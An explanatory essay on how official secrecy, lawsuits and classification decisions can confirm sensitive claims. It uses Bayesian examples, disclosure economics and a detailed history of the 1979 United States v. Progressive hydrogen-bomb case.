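# How government secrecy and suppression can confirm what is sensitive

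## Official secrecy and what a ban tells an observer

Official secrecy is the practice of keeping government information from the public, usually for national security. Governments do this mainly through classification. Officials judge that releasing a document or fact would do harm, assign it a level of secrecy, and let only people with a clearance see it. Outsiders do not see this process while the information stays inside the government. But when someone outside obtains the information, or works it out independently, and is about to publish it, officials who want to stop that person often have to act in public. Observers may then conclude that the information is correct.

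The United States Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (roughly, plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified or removed from the category. Under the born-secret doctrine, this information is secret from the moment it exists, even if no official has seen it, so a private citizen working from library books could in principle produce a state secret. In *Born Classified*, James Goodale (1979), a newspaper lawyer and an executive of the New York Times Company, quoted the government's explanation that Congress wanted to keep sensitive information from getting out before officials could assess its importance. He objected that every invention combines facts already in the public domain, so on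 this theory any nuclear invention would become government property at once.

A prior restraint is a court order that forbids publication in advance, and American judges very rarely grant one. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, the government's suit against a magazine that planned to print an article on the hydrogen bomb, the federal judge Warren (1979) wrote that such a request comes to court under "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity". He relied on an exception from a 1931 Supreme Court decision for such things as the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime. Redaction is a milder measure, in which officials strike out the sensitive passages and let the rest appear. In the magazine's case, too, the government wanted to remove only certain technical passages.

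### What outsiders can learn

Confirmation is what an outsider learns about the truth of a claim from the way an informed authority reacts to it. For example, a plane-spotter might write on a website that a new type of aircraft flies at night from a certain airfield. If the defence ministry makes the website remove the post, readers who saw it may think it more likely that the aircraft exists and flies from there.

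If a ministry has a plane-spotter's post about an airfield removed, people who read the post may learn that the ministry cares about the airfield, even if the plane-spotter was wrong about the aircraft. This is an attention signal, which indicates that a subject matters but not whether any particular claim about it is true. Someone who never saw the post and finds only a notice that the ministry had a page removed learns only that something is hidden. Even that requires a baseline, an idea of what would have been there if nothing had been removed. A report's page numbers provide one when they jump from 11 to 13, because readers expect a page 12.

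A ban can show that officials are paying attention to a subject without confirming any particular claim about it. If the ministry removes every post about the airfield, right or wrong, it strongly signals its interest in the airfield but doesn't confirm what any post says. The definition of Restricted Data is similar, since it covers "all data" on certain subjects, whether or not the data are correct. An outsider who learns only that officials regard a page as Restricted Data learns that it concerns nuclear weapons or materials, which the outsider could probably tell by reading it.

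Other rules come much closer to confirming what is sensitive. Under procedures that the United States government announced in 1967 and 1972, researchers could work openly on new methods of separating isotopes (a step in making special nuclear material) until a method showed a reasonable potential to produce practical quantities, at which point the work became secret. Because secrecy depended on that potential, an outsider who noticed such a project go quiet had some reason to think the method was working, though the researchers might equally have run out of money.

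Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), a philosophical catalogue of the ways true information can cause harm, describes something close to the attention signal. It separates data hazards, which lie in specific details such as a blueprint, from idea hazards, which lie in general ideas that a capable reader could develop alone. It also identifies an attention hazard, in which merely drawing attention to a potent idea increases risk, even when the idea is already "known" and in print. Bostrom argues that there are countless ways of doing harm, and an adversary has to find out which would work best. If a country focuses its public concern on viruses, an adversary may take this as a sign that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemicals.

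Bostrom says that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who discovers the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable and put more effort into it. An attention signal can therefore create an attention hazard, and so can public debate, as in the virus example. Confirmation fits his scheme less well, because he considers only true information and does not ask how anyone comes to believe it.

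The example is *Spycatcher*, the memoir of the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright, which Bostrom calls rather dull and which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. This is thin evidence, because the sales show that the ban brought the book readers, but not whether those readers believed it any more than they would have otherwise. The case also can't be used to estimate how often suppression backfires, because a ban that works leaves no bestseller to cite. Bostrom says that he is cataloguing hazards, not trying to determine how common or serious they are.

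### How much one lawsuit tells

Confirmation comes in degrees, and Bayes' rule gives a way to measure it. The rule is easiest to use with odds. If an observer thinks there is one chance in ten that a claim is true, the odds are 1 to 9. After the observer sees a reaction, such as a lawsuit:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the reaction if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The economist Paul Milgrom starts from the same formula in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), and calls news "neutral" if it is equally probable whatever the truth is. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the news gives nobody a reason to change their mind.

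Suppose there are ten ideas for how a secret device works, exactly one of them is right, and an outside observer has no reason to prefer any of them. Someone publishes an article describing one of the ten. The agency that guards the secret knows which idea is right. It sues with probability 0.9 if the article describes the right idea. If the article describes a wrong one, the agency still sues with probability 0.05, perhaps because the article contains something else sensitive. These probabilities are invented for illustration.

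Before the agency sues, an observer gives the article a 0.10 probability of being right, or odds of 1 to 9. The probability of a lawsuit is 0.9 if the article is right and 0.05 if it is wrong, a likelihood ratio of 18. The lawsuit therefore raises the odds to 2 to 1, and the probability that the article is right to 0.67.

Counting cases gives the same figure. Of 1,000 such articles, 100 would have the right idea and 900 a wrong one. The agency would sue over 90 of the first group and 45 of the second, so 90 of its 135 lawsuits, or two in three, would be over the right idea.

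The lawsuit saves the observer roughly half the work without disclosing any technical facts. Without it, an observer who tests the ten ideas one after another will need 5.5 tests on average to find the right one, counting the successful test. After the lawsuit, the observer tests the challenged idea first. There is a two-thirds chance that this idea is right and one test is enough. Otherwise, the right idea is among the other nine, and the observer will find it on the sixth test on average. The expected number of tests is therefore ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 6, or about 2.7.

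The example assumes that the article's author chose among the ten ideas no better than chance. A competent author would do better, so the observer would start from a probability higher than 0.10, and the lawsuit would add to a belief that was already fairly strong.

### What makes the signal strong or weak

The most important figure in the example is 0.05. Selectivity is how much more often an authority restricts true and sensitive claims than false or harmless ones. The next table shows what happens when the agency becomes less selective but still sues over the right idea 90 per cent of the time.

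| Share of wrong ideas over which the agency sues | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the challenged idea is right | Expected number of ideas to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 0.67 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 0.17 | 5.2 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.10 | 5.5 |

In the last row, the agency treats right and wrong ideas alike, so its lawsuit is neutral news in Milgrom's sense and doesn't change the observer's belief about whether the idea is right.

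An agency could in theory protect its secret by suing indiscriminately, but to bring the probability down to 0.17, it would have to take 450 wrong articles to court out of every 1,000 published, up from 45. No American court would allow this, given the presumption against prior restraint. Warren wrote that few things other than grave national security concerns are sufficient to override the freedom of the press. This presumption protects publishers by forcing the government to pick its cases, and the more carefully the government picks them, the more an observer can learn from each one. Strict limits on censorship therefore affect how much censorship reveals, although the two are usually treated as separate problems.

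A government reaction that takes more effort probably tells outsiders more. An official can stamp a doubtful page secret in a few seconds, and may well do so to be safe. A lawsuit requires lawyers and sworn statements and exposes the agency to press coverage, so the agency has little reason to sue over nonsense. This is an inference from incentives, and a badly advised agency could still do so.

If an agency sued over every article on bomb design and never over an article on bridges, observers could not use its lawsuits to tell which bomb design was right, but they would still know that the agency considered the subject dangerous.

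How much an observer learns also depends on how many candidates they started with. With the likelihood ratio still at 18, a specialist who has narrowed the possibilities to two would see a lawsuit over one of them raise its probability from 0.50 to 0.95. For someone with a hundred candidates, the same lawsuit raises the probability only from 0.01 to 0.15, and the expected number of tests falls from 50.5 to about 43. An agency considering what a lawsuit would reveal therefore has to consider who is observing, because the observers left most certain are those who were already close to the answer.

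The example assumed that the agency knows the truth. Suppose it can recognise the right idea only half the time, and that in the other half it sues over 13.5 per cent of articles regardless of content, which is the rate at which the well-informed agency sues overall. The probability that it sues over the right idea drops to about 0.52, the probability that it sues over a wrong one rises to about 0.09, and the likelihood ratio falls from 18 to 5.6. A lawsuit now raises the observer's probability that the idea is right from 0.10 to only 0.38. If the agency knew nothing, its lawsuits would confirm nothing, however often it sued. Outsiders can therefore learn something from a nuclear weapons laboratory's reaction to an article about weapons that they could not learn from a town council's.

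Inaction is also evidence, provided the observer is confident that the agency has read the article. If the selective agency of the first example lets an article pass, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.95, and the probability that the article is right falls from 0.10 to about 0.01.

### When silence gives the holder away

By 1981, economists had worked out much of the logic of silence in markets where the seller knows the quality of the goods and the buyer does not. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) explained it with a box of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of the box that it holds at most a hundred apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may use any true label, even a vague one such as "at least three apples", or leave the box unlabelled, but may not lie.

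Suppose the box has no label. A seller with three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more, so a buyer can rule out three and, by the same reasoning, every other number above zero, which means the box must be empty. Similarly, buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Buyers always assume the lowest number the label allows, and a seller who foresees this does best to state the true number. Economists call this reasoning unraveling.

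The proof is by contradiction. If two sellers with goods of different quality made the same statement, buyers would pay a price between the values of the two goods. The seller of the better goods would then gain by stating their exact quality, and so would stop making the shared statement. Grossman shows that this holds even for a monopolist, and for buyers who have never dealt with the seller.

Milgrom reached the same result with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each one. In equilibrium, the buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that whatever the salesman has concealed is as unfavourable as it could be, so the salesman discloses everything that matters. Milgrom sets aside as unreasonable another equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores all reports, because a buyer who has heard something relevant cannot credibly resolve to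 act as if he had not. Likewise, an outsider who has watched a government sue cannot credibly resolve to ignore the lawsuit.

A seller wants the buyer to think well of the goods, whereas an official with a secret wants outsiders to keep doubting a true claim. A press office that never lies might deny false stories about a secret programme nine times out of ten and say nothing about true ones. Silence is then ten times as likely when a story is true as when it is false (a likelihood ratio of 1 divided by 0.1), so it raises the probability of one of ten equally likely stories from 0.10 to 0.53. Although the office never lies or states the secret, its honest denials of other stories make its silence evidence that a story is true.

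Both results depend on conditions that often fail outside a market stall and fail even more often in government. Grossman justifies the rule against lying by supposing that anybody can check the seller's statement after the sale without effort or expense, as a buyer can count apples. Outsiders cannot check what an official says about a secret this way. If they think officials will sometimes deny true stories, a denial becomes much less informative, and the absence of one becomes less informative too. Grossman also looked at goods whose quality a seller cannot cheaply prove, and found that buyers judge these goods by the warranty and are suspicious of a seller who offers less than complete cover. Similarly, outsiders who cannot check an agency's words have to judge by what it does and what it gives up to do it.

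Buyers must also be able to notice that the seller is holding something back. Milgrom acknowledges that his model takes this to an extreme, since the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". An outsider who does not know that a programme exists cannot notice silence about it. Milgrom also considers a milder case, in which the buyer has time for only a few of the seller's many facts, so the seller presents the best ones. The buyer then assumes that the remaining facts are no better than the least impressive one presented, but does not assume the worst about them.

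Disclosure may itself do harm. Ronald Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, calls information proprietary if releasing it could change a company's future earnings, and is not surprised that managers seldom release it. He is puzzled that they also withhold forecasts whose release would move the share price without harming the business. One answer, which other economists have since built on, is that investors cannot be sure the manager has a forecast to release.

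This last condition matters most for secrecy, and the apples show how much difference it makes. Suppose that half of all sellers have never counted their apples and have no way to prove it. Every number of apples is equally likely. Let *t* be the number of apples for which buyers are willing to pay when a box has no label. Sellers who have counted more than *t* will label their boxes. The unlabelled boxes therefore come from sellers who never counted, with 50 apples on average, and from sellers who counted fewer than *t*, with *t*/2 on average. Buyers pay for the average content of an unlabelled box:

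*t* = (½ × 50 + ½ × *t*/100 × *t*/2) ÷ (½ + ½ × *t*/100)

The solution is about 41, so a silent seller now gets the price of 41 apples instead of none. A seller with ten apples can stay silent and pass for one who never counted. If only one seller in ten has not counted, the solution is 24, and if only one in a hundred has not, it is still 9. A small doubt about whether a seller has counted is therefore enough to stop the unraveling well short of the bottom.

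The economics paper *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* studies an audience that is unsure about the facts and also unsure whether the speaker knows them. Its example is Alberto Gonzales, a former United States attorney general, whose motives it still describes as murky some ten years later. When a witness says little, listeners cannot tell ignorance from concealment, and the standard result no longer holds.

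An official may also be silent for mundane reasons, such as being on holiday or under orders to leave a whole class of questions alone. Suppose the earlier press office, which denies nine in ten false stories, now leaves half of all inquiries unanswered, whatever they concern. Out of 1,000 stories, it is still silent on all 100 true ones, but also on 495 false ones instead of 90. Silence now raises the probability that a story is true from 0.10 to only 0.17. The drawback for the office is that it lets 405 false stories stand that it would otherwise have denied.

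## How the 1979 hydrogen-bomb lawsuit confirmed the article it tried to stop

*The Progressive* was a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000 and a long record of opposing the nuclear arms race. In 1978 its editor, Erwin Knoll, and its managing editor, Samuel Day, asked the freelance writer Howard Morland to research the secrecy around the hydrogen bomb. Morland had flown for the Air Force and taken a few science courses in college, and he had no security clearance. He spent six months reading encyclopedias, recruitment brochures and environmental reports, interviewing scientists and officials, and touring weapons factories. Morland (2005) recalls wanting to promote disarmament and, once he saw that the government might object, to provoke a test case against the Atomic Energy Act.

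In October 1978, while Morland was still at work, Representative Ronald Dellums of California wrote to the Energy Department, which ran the country's nuclear weapons plants, to ask why it expected a shortage of plutonium. One question was whether a new weapon would need more plutonium than those it would replace. Three weeks later the department replied that it could not answer most of his questions in an unclassified letter, and that the list of questions itself contained secret Restricted Data. *The H-Bomb Secret* (Knoll, Morland and colleagues, 1979), a reprint of the article and the magazine's coverage of the case, points out that Dellums could have obtained the answers privately, as a member of Congress with a need to know, but chose not to. A speaker on Minnesota Public Radio (1979) said that Dellums's letter was now locked in a safe.

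If someone asks whether a certain warhead is using up the plutonium and officials classify the question, people who remember it may suspect that the answer is yes. In this case they could not learn much, because the department classified the whole list without indicating which question had prompted the decision. It may also have been ready to classify any question about plutonium needs, whatever the answer. In that case, the classification showed only that plutonium was a sensitive subject, which Dellums already knew.

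### A request to check the article

In February 1979, Day sent a draft of Morland's article to four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, a government research centre near Chicago that did not design weapons. Alexander DeVolpi, Gerald Marsh, Theodore Postol and George Stanford had no classified knowledge of how the fusion part of a hydrogen bomb works. DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues recount in *Born Secret* (1981) that the four found serious technical errors in the draft and a couple of ideas that were new to them and seemed plausible. They agreed they could not tell how closely Morland's diagrams matched real warheads, or even workable ones. The draft contained none of the necessary numbers, and they thought a country starting from it would still need a multibillion-dollar programme.

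Another copy reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who urged the magazine not to print the article and then passed the draft to the Energy Department. The department did not respond at once. Day himself then had the final version delivered to the department, with a letter asking it to verify the article's technical accuracy. DeVolpi and his co-authors place the delivery in early March, but Warren, the judge who heard the case, dated it to February 27 in his findings of fact.

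The department declined to check the article, but on March 1 its general counsel telephoned the editors and told them it contained Restricted Data. The next day an assistant secretary, Duane Sewell, met them and said the department objected only to certain portions, which it would help them rewrite. The Restricted Data label alone was little evidence that the article was accurate, since incorrect data can be Restricted Data too. But Sewell also told them that publication would help foreign nations develop hydrogen bombs, and a wholly mistaken article would be unlikely to do that. So the editors, but nobody outside the conversation, already had some reason to think Morland was at least partly right.

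On March 7 the magazine's lawyer told the department that the magazine would publish unless the government promptly obtained a restraining order. The government sued in Madison on March 8. The judge there disqualified himself, and the case passed to Robert Warren in Milwaukee, who issued a temporary restraining order on March 9.

### Why Warren stopped the article

Warren granted a preliminary injunction on March 26, which barred publication until the case was decided, and signed his findings two days later. He thought no one could build a bomb from the article alone, because that would also take a large, sophisticated industry and a group of resourceful scientists. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country move faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". His example was that French physicists in the late 1930s had left an elementary step out of their equation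 for a nuclear chain reaction, and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. He added that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb about 26 years after the first American test, which suggested to him that the information was harder to obtain than the magazine claimed.

The judge first offered to send the dispute to a panel of five mediators, but the editors refused to negotiate over censorship. He then reasoned that a wrong ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press but could be corrected by a later judge, whereas a wrong ruling against the government could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation", which nobody could correct. Because of this "disparity of risk", he treated the technical passages like troop movements in wartime.

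Warren's argument about the disparity of risk compares expected harms. A small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh a large chance of a modest one, so he did not have to find that publication would probably lead to war. But the argument also requires the injunction to reduce the danger, and his opinion does not consider whether the evidence the government filed to obtain the injunction might help a foreign weapons programme.

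Researchers waste effort on blind alleys because they do not know in advance which approach will work. An article that offers one more plausible approach doesn't remove this problem unless readers have some reason to believe it is right. DeVolpi and colleagues argue that without official verification, Morland's material had essentially no potential value to another nation. The French example suggests that they may go too far, since the French physicists had overlooked an idea that any competent colleague could check once it occurred to him. Morland's article was useful without an endorsement insofar as a foreign scientist could check its concepts by calculation. An endorsement mattered a great deal for any concepts that would take years of expensive work to check.

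### What the public affidavits confirmed

To win, the government had to persuade Warren that publication would do grave and irreparable harm. Officials could hardly do that without vouching for the article's accuracy. The court let them do so in sealed filings that only the judge and people with clearances could read, and they put much of the technical detail there. They also filed public affidavits, and the magazine printed excerpts from them in May 1979 under the title *The United States vs. The Progressive*.

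Jack Rosengren, a physicist who advised the government on nuclear weapons, wrote the most revealing affidavit. He said that Morland's article went far beyond any other publication in identifying "the particular design used in the thermonuclear weapons in the U.S. stockpile". He explained that many designs were feasible, that earlier publications had mixed correct hints with incorrect ones, and that the American type was far better than any other known type. A foreign scientist could learn from the affidavit that the article was right and that the alternatives were not worth pursuing.

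The defence secretary, Harold Brown, swore that the disputed material "describes correctly, in general, the basic principles" of a thermonuclear weapon. Brown had a doctorate in physics and had directed Livermore, one of the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons. The Energy Department had declined Day's February request to verify the article's accuracy, but Brown had now in effect done so under oath.

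Other statements also confirmed parts of the article. The directors of both weapons laboratories stated publicly that it contained the idea behind the first successful American hydrogen bomb, which Morland had not claimed. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the bomb, wrote that Morland had described the essential design correctly despite some technical errors. Even a witness who played down the danger conceded in an affidavit that Morland had correctly identified the general method. Another witness pointed out that the basic secret lay in the first two passages the government wanted to delete, eleven lines in all. By seeking to delete only certain passages, the government restricted the magazine less than a total ban would have, but it also showed anyone who could see its list of deletions where to look.

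Warren's findings, which anyone can read in the law reports, then gave the affidavits the authority of a court. In words close to Rosengren's, he found that Morland's account was more comprehensive and accurate than any earlier publication, and that the public literature contained no correct description of the type of design used in American weapons.

An observer can learn much more from a sworn statement of this kind than from the lawsuit itself. In the earlier example of ten ideas for a secret device, a selective agency's lawsuit raised the odds that an article was right from 1:9 to 2:1. Suppose a well-informed official then swears that the article is right, and the probability that he would do so is 0.9 if it is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 90, so the odds rise to 180:1, a probability of more than 0.99. But if officials who want to win a case would swear that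 three in ten wrong articles are right, the likelihood ratio is only 3 and the probability rises only to 0.86. As before, the figures are invented.

There was reason to suspect the government of exaggerating. DeVolpi and his co-authors recall the espionage case against Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the United States executed in 1953. At the trial, the government presented a machinist's sketches of the atomic bomb as vital secrets. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, said at a 1954 hearing that the material was of minor value and that he would never say so publicly. His remark became public only in 1979. The physicists thought Brown had exaggerated the article's usefulness to small groups, but they doubted that officials would mislead a federal court outright so soon after Watergate. A false statement about the basic principles would also have been risky, because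 the magazine might find an expert to expose it. The magazine had trouble finding experts at first, but it later obtained an affidavit from Ray Kidder, a physicist who had designed weapons at Livermore. Kidder's first letter to Bethe about the case, dated April 3, stayed secret until 2001 (Morland 2002).

Some prominent outsiders believed the government without seeing the article. Jeremy Stone, director of the Federation of American Scientists, and Henry Kendall, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, sharply criticised the magazine. Both declined an offer to read the article and testify. This is some evidence that educated readers updated their beliefs as the arithmetic suggests they should, although the two men may have been more convinced that the article was dangerous than that any particular diagram was right.

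### How harmless documents combined

About six weeks after the first filings, the four Argonne physicists wrote to Senator John Glenn, who chaired a subcommittee on nuclear proliferation. They explained that the public documents, taken together, identified the design concept the government was suing to protect. Their argument depended on four affidavits.

| Affidavit | Content open to the public | Why it looked harmless alone |
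|---|---|---|
| Jack Rosengren | Morland had identified the design used in American weapons | It contained no diagrams, and the court had barred publication of Morland's |
| Harold Brown | Morland had the basic principles right, in general | It named none of the principles |
| DeVolpi, Marsh and Stanford | Morland's diagrams were much like some in a published encyclopedia | The encyclopedia was in libraries, and the three physicists had no inside knowledge of the hydrogen bomb |
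| Theodore Postol, open half | A list of references, with page numbers | The references were elementary books and articles |

Rosengren's affidavit and the one by DeVolpi, Marsh and Stanford together implied that the encyclopedia drawing was close to the design of real American weapons. Neither did so alone. Rosengren's affidavit revealed that a freelance writer had arrived at the right concepts from public sources, which might encourage a foreign scientist to try the same, but it did not reveal what the concepts were. The affidavit by DeVolpi, Marsh and Stanford showed that two sets of drawings resembled each other, but gave readers no way to tell whether either was correct. The encyclopedia had printed its drawing with an article by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors, but before the affidavits, readers could not be sure that it was more than an artist's guess.

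Postol wrote a long affidavit to show that Morland's ideas followed from elementary physics. The magazine's lawyer, Earl Munson, expected the government to classify the technical part, so he split the affidavit in two. The government classified the half that contained the reasoning but left the list of references open, including the page numbers for the relevant ideas. Classifying the reasoning indicated that officials thought it worth hiding, and the references showed where Postol had found the material for it. Munson pointed out the inconsistency, but the government left the list as it was. It later released a censored version of the classified half with the page numbers deleted, so anyone who compared it with the open list could see exactly what the government considered sensitive.

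Reviewers usually decide whether to classify a document by looking for secrets in that document. Someone checking these affidavits against a classification guide, which lists secret items one by one, could have passed each of them without an obvious mistake. The secret lay in the connections between the affidavits, and some of those connections did not exist when the affidavits were written. When DeVolpi, Marsh and Stanford compared Morland's diagrams with the encyclopedia, they had not seen the government's affidavits and did not know that officials would vouch for the diagrams. The government at first objected to their comparison, then allowed it. Rosengren's affidavit is harder to excuse, because even by itself it broke the standard practice of never confirming or denying what outsiders publish about classified subjects.

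To see how strong the combined evidence was, suppose a reader is 99 per cent sure that Morland's diagrams are right and 80 per cent sure that the encyclopedia drawing shows the same thing. The reader should then give the drawing about an 80 per cent chance of being right. If it began as one of ten equally plausible proposals, testing it first reduces the expected number of proposals to test from 5.5 to 2. This reader has not read any of Morland's article, so an injunction against publishing it would not prevent the inference.

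Postol noticed the problem when he read the government's affidavits on the plane home from Madison. He telephoned Munson, who told the United States attorney and offered to help protect the documents. The attorney did not respond positively, and the Energy Department's director of classification showed no interest in retrieving them. Soon afterwards, *The Washington Post* published the affidavits.

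### Whether the confirmation was deliberate

In their letter to Glenn, the four physicists suggested that officials might have confirmed the article to make it appear more sensitive and so obtain a legal precedent for prior restraint. DeVolpi and colleagues later explained that if officials were confident of winning, each confirmation carried little risk for them, because they expected the article to stay secret. Confirming the article also made winning more likely, since a judge would be more reluctant to release an article that the defence secretary had vouched for.

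The circumstances lend this some support. Brown was a physicist and former head of a weapons laboratory, and DeVolpi and his co-authors doubt that he could have overlooked the effect of his statement. Rosengren could have kept his specific remarks in his sealed affidavits. The physicists also suggested a harmless statement for the public record, that the article described some principles of a thermonuclear weapon, partly correctly and partly incorrectly. The government certainly cared about the precedent. When a *Los Angeles Times* editor asked Energy Secretary James Schlesinger whether the precedent or the article itself concerned him, he answered, "Both. Either would be sufficient."

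Other facts do not fit a deliberate plan. Leaving page numbers in Postol's reading list did not help the government's case, and if anything it gave Warren a reason to doubt that officials took the secret seriously. Letting the encyclopedia comparison through was worse, because it supported the magazine's argument that the information was already public. A plan would also have had to assume that an injunction could contain the article, although more than a dozen people had reportedly seen an early draft and copies were circulating. The physicists call this assumption almost incredible. They say they do not know who decided to release the affidavits, and that officials who appear to be following a plan have often just not thought far enough ahead.

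The physicists cite no document or witness showing that anyone in the government intended to give away a secret. They were also not neutral, since they had testified for the magazine or its supporters. It is reasonable to conclude that officials emphasised the article's accuracy on purpose, because they could not have won otherwise. But they may not have realised how much they were confirming, and carelessness explains the page numbers and the ignored warnings at least as well as intent does.

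### The letter, the library shelf and the contest

The physicists had written to Glenn asking for a congressional investigation. After about a month, his committee sent the letter to the Energy Department for comment, and the department classified it. By then copies had gone to reporters and to Hugh DeWitt, a Livermore physicist. DeWitt had mailed one to Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, hours before learning that the letter was secret. Hansen sent copies to newspapers around the country.

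*The Daily Californian*, a student newspaper at Berkeley, printed excerpts from the letter on June 11. The government obtained a court order against further publication, but the students printed the entire letter on June 13. The Michigan Daily (1979) printed it on July 24 and noted that student papers in Illinois and Wisconsin had also done so. It reported that the government had threatened the Berkeley editors with ten years in prison but had taken no further action. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, seven newspapers eventually carried the letter.

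Readers could interpret the classification of this letter in two ways. The physicists had cited only public documents, so it could confirm that the way they had connected them revealed a secret. But the letter also accused the department of mishandling secrets, which gave officials an obvious motive to hide it even if the reasoning was worthless. The Berkeley editors called the classification political. When they asked the department's security chief to explain it, he said he could not because they were not cleared to know. As DeVolpi and his co-authors acknowledge, a classification officer with a sound technical reason could not have revealed it without making matters worse. The suspicion of a cover-up therefore made the classification weaker evidence about the physics, though it also brought the letter many more readers.

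In May 1979, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union searched the public library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and found a 1956 progress report on weapons development that officials had declassified by mistake. A similar report from 1958 was also available. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the information was already public. The government replied that the 1956 report did not reveal the secret and that a reader would need Morland's article to understand it. Warren refused the request in June, in a classified opinion that the defendants could not read. The government's argument helped it keep the injunction, but it also implied that Morland's article was accurate enough to explain a genuine weapons report, which gave anyone with an unofficial copy a further reason to trust it.

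Hansen had already found a more direct way to use the department's reactions. As a hobby, he ran a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public information. He submitted the entries to the department for clearance, and the winner would be the first person whose design the department classified. This made officials the judges, but their decisions would have identified the best design only if they classified accurate designs and cleared inaccurate ones.

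In August, Hansen wrote to Senator Charles Percy to show how much an amateur could work out, and to complain that the government had not prosecuted prominent scientists who, he claimed, had revealed secrets. He had not seen Morland's article. The department classified his letter and obtained a restraining order against *The Daily Californian*, but the *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter on September 16. The *Chicago Tribune* had told the government that it planned to print parts of it too.

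### The government withdraws

The government dropped the case the next day. A Justice Department spokesman said Hansen's letter had disclosed the key principles (Babcock and O'Toole, 1979, *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*). This explanation implied that Hansen's letter was accurate too, since it could make the lawsuit pointless only if it contained much the same secret as Morland's article. But the government had other reasons to give up. The appeals court had just heard the case, most of the press now supported the magazine, and Knoll believed that the government withdrew because it was going to lose. An official who needs an excuse may well overstate what an amateur has discovered, and Morland later found obvious errors in Hansen's design.

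The government's lawyers also asked the court to let them protect their sealed filings, some of which they said were more sensitive than the article. They had explained in an earlier brief that their filings discussed the concepts in more detail and more accurately than the article did, and provided "official confirmation" of them. So the government regarded confirmation as worth keeping secret, separately from the information it confirmed, even though Brown and Rosengren had already given some confirmation in public.

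The government kept supplying more confirmation. In its public brief to the appeals court, it argued that Morland could "write accurately about the H-bomb secret" only because someone with access to secrets had guided him. Accusing someone of leaking a secret generally implies that the secret is true. Energy Department officials told Babcock and O'Toole's sources that Hansen's letter resembled the government's sealed briefs in places, and suspicion fell on scientists at Argonne and Livermore. DeVolpi and Marsh, who had clearances, compared the documents and could not find the similarities. In September 1980, the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

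The appeals court lifted the injunction on September 28, 1979, and *The Progressive* printed the article unchanged in its November issue. Knoll told The Harvard Crimson that the case had so far cost the magazine $150,000 in legal fees. In the reprint, Knoll and colleagues claim that the attempt to suppress the article disclosed far more technical information than the article did. They had an interest in saying so, but the government's remark about its own filings makes the claim easier to believe, at least for the court papers as a whole.

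A month later the magazine published a page of corrections, and Morland's account of how he compiled them is the clearest record of what one outsider learned from the lawsuit. He and the editors had refused security clearances, so they could not read the sealed filings or discuss them with their own lawyers. But he gathered that errors in his description had become important in the case, and he began listing possible corrections. Press coverage suggested one change. An anonymous correspondent at a naval laboratory sent him a newspaper clipping and vouched for its accuracy. The report from the Los Alamos library and Hansen's letter gave him more clues. After the case ended, Morland read censored versions of the court papers, noticed that the government's experts attached great importance to a feature he had thought incidental, and reexamined it.

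Without the lawsuit, Morland would have had no list of disputed errors, and probably no anonymous correspondent. His corrections also show how little detail the public affidavits had confirmed. Brown had vouched for the basic principles "in general", and Bethe had mentioned technical errors without listing them in public. Morland concluded that several of the ideas the government had tried hardest to suppress were wrong, so a reader who took Brown's and Bethe's statements as endorsing every line would have been misled.

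## Whether the government should have stayed silent

Ray Kidder, the Livermore physicist who gave the magazine an affidavit, argued that if the government was going to lose its lawsuit, it should have let Morland's article appear without comment. He made the argument in private letters to Hans Bethe, whose affidavit Warren had cited when he stopped the article. Kidder believed Bethe had signed the affidavit without seeing all the relevant information and proposed that they debate the question by post. They exchanged ten letters in the spring and summer of 1979. Morland (2002) published all ten in *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* after the government declassified the secret ones.

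### The Soviet lectures

Kidder's main evidence concerned Leonid Rudakov, a Soviet physicist who toured American fusion laboratories in the summer of 1976. Researchers there hoped to produce energy by compressing tiny pellets of fuel. Rudakov spoke openly about an approach that the American laboratories kept secret because of its connection to hydrogen bombs. After he left, officials in Washington called the laboratories and urged them to keep the talk quiet and stay noncommittal about its importance.

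The trade magazine *Laser Focus* described Rudakov's approach that September anyway. In October, the journal *Science* reported the telephone calls under the headline "U.S. Puts Wraps on Latest Soviet Work" and repeated a joke that the research was "classified at Sandia but declassified in Russia". Sandia is an American weapons laboratory. Rudakov had also published the work in a Soviet physics journal. Physics Today's *Sandia and Kurchatov groups claim electron‐beam fusion* (1977) later mentioned his group's experimental results as ordinary scientific news.

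Fusion researchers could judge Rudakov's physics from his lectures and published results, so the telephone calls did little to confirm it. The calls mainly drew attention to the work by showing that American officials connected it with something secret. *Laser Focus* had described the approach without mentioning bombs, while *Science* pointed out that this kind of research was inevitably related to the hydrogen bomb but did not describe the approach. A reader needed both articles to make the connection, and one of them was largely about the attempt to suppress the matter.

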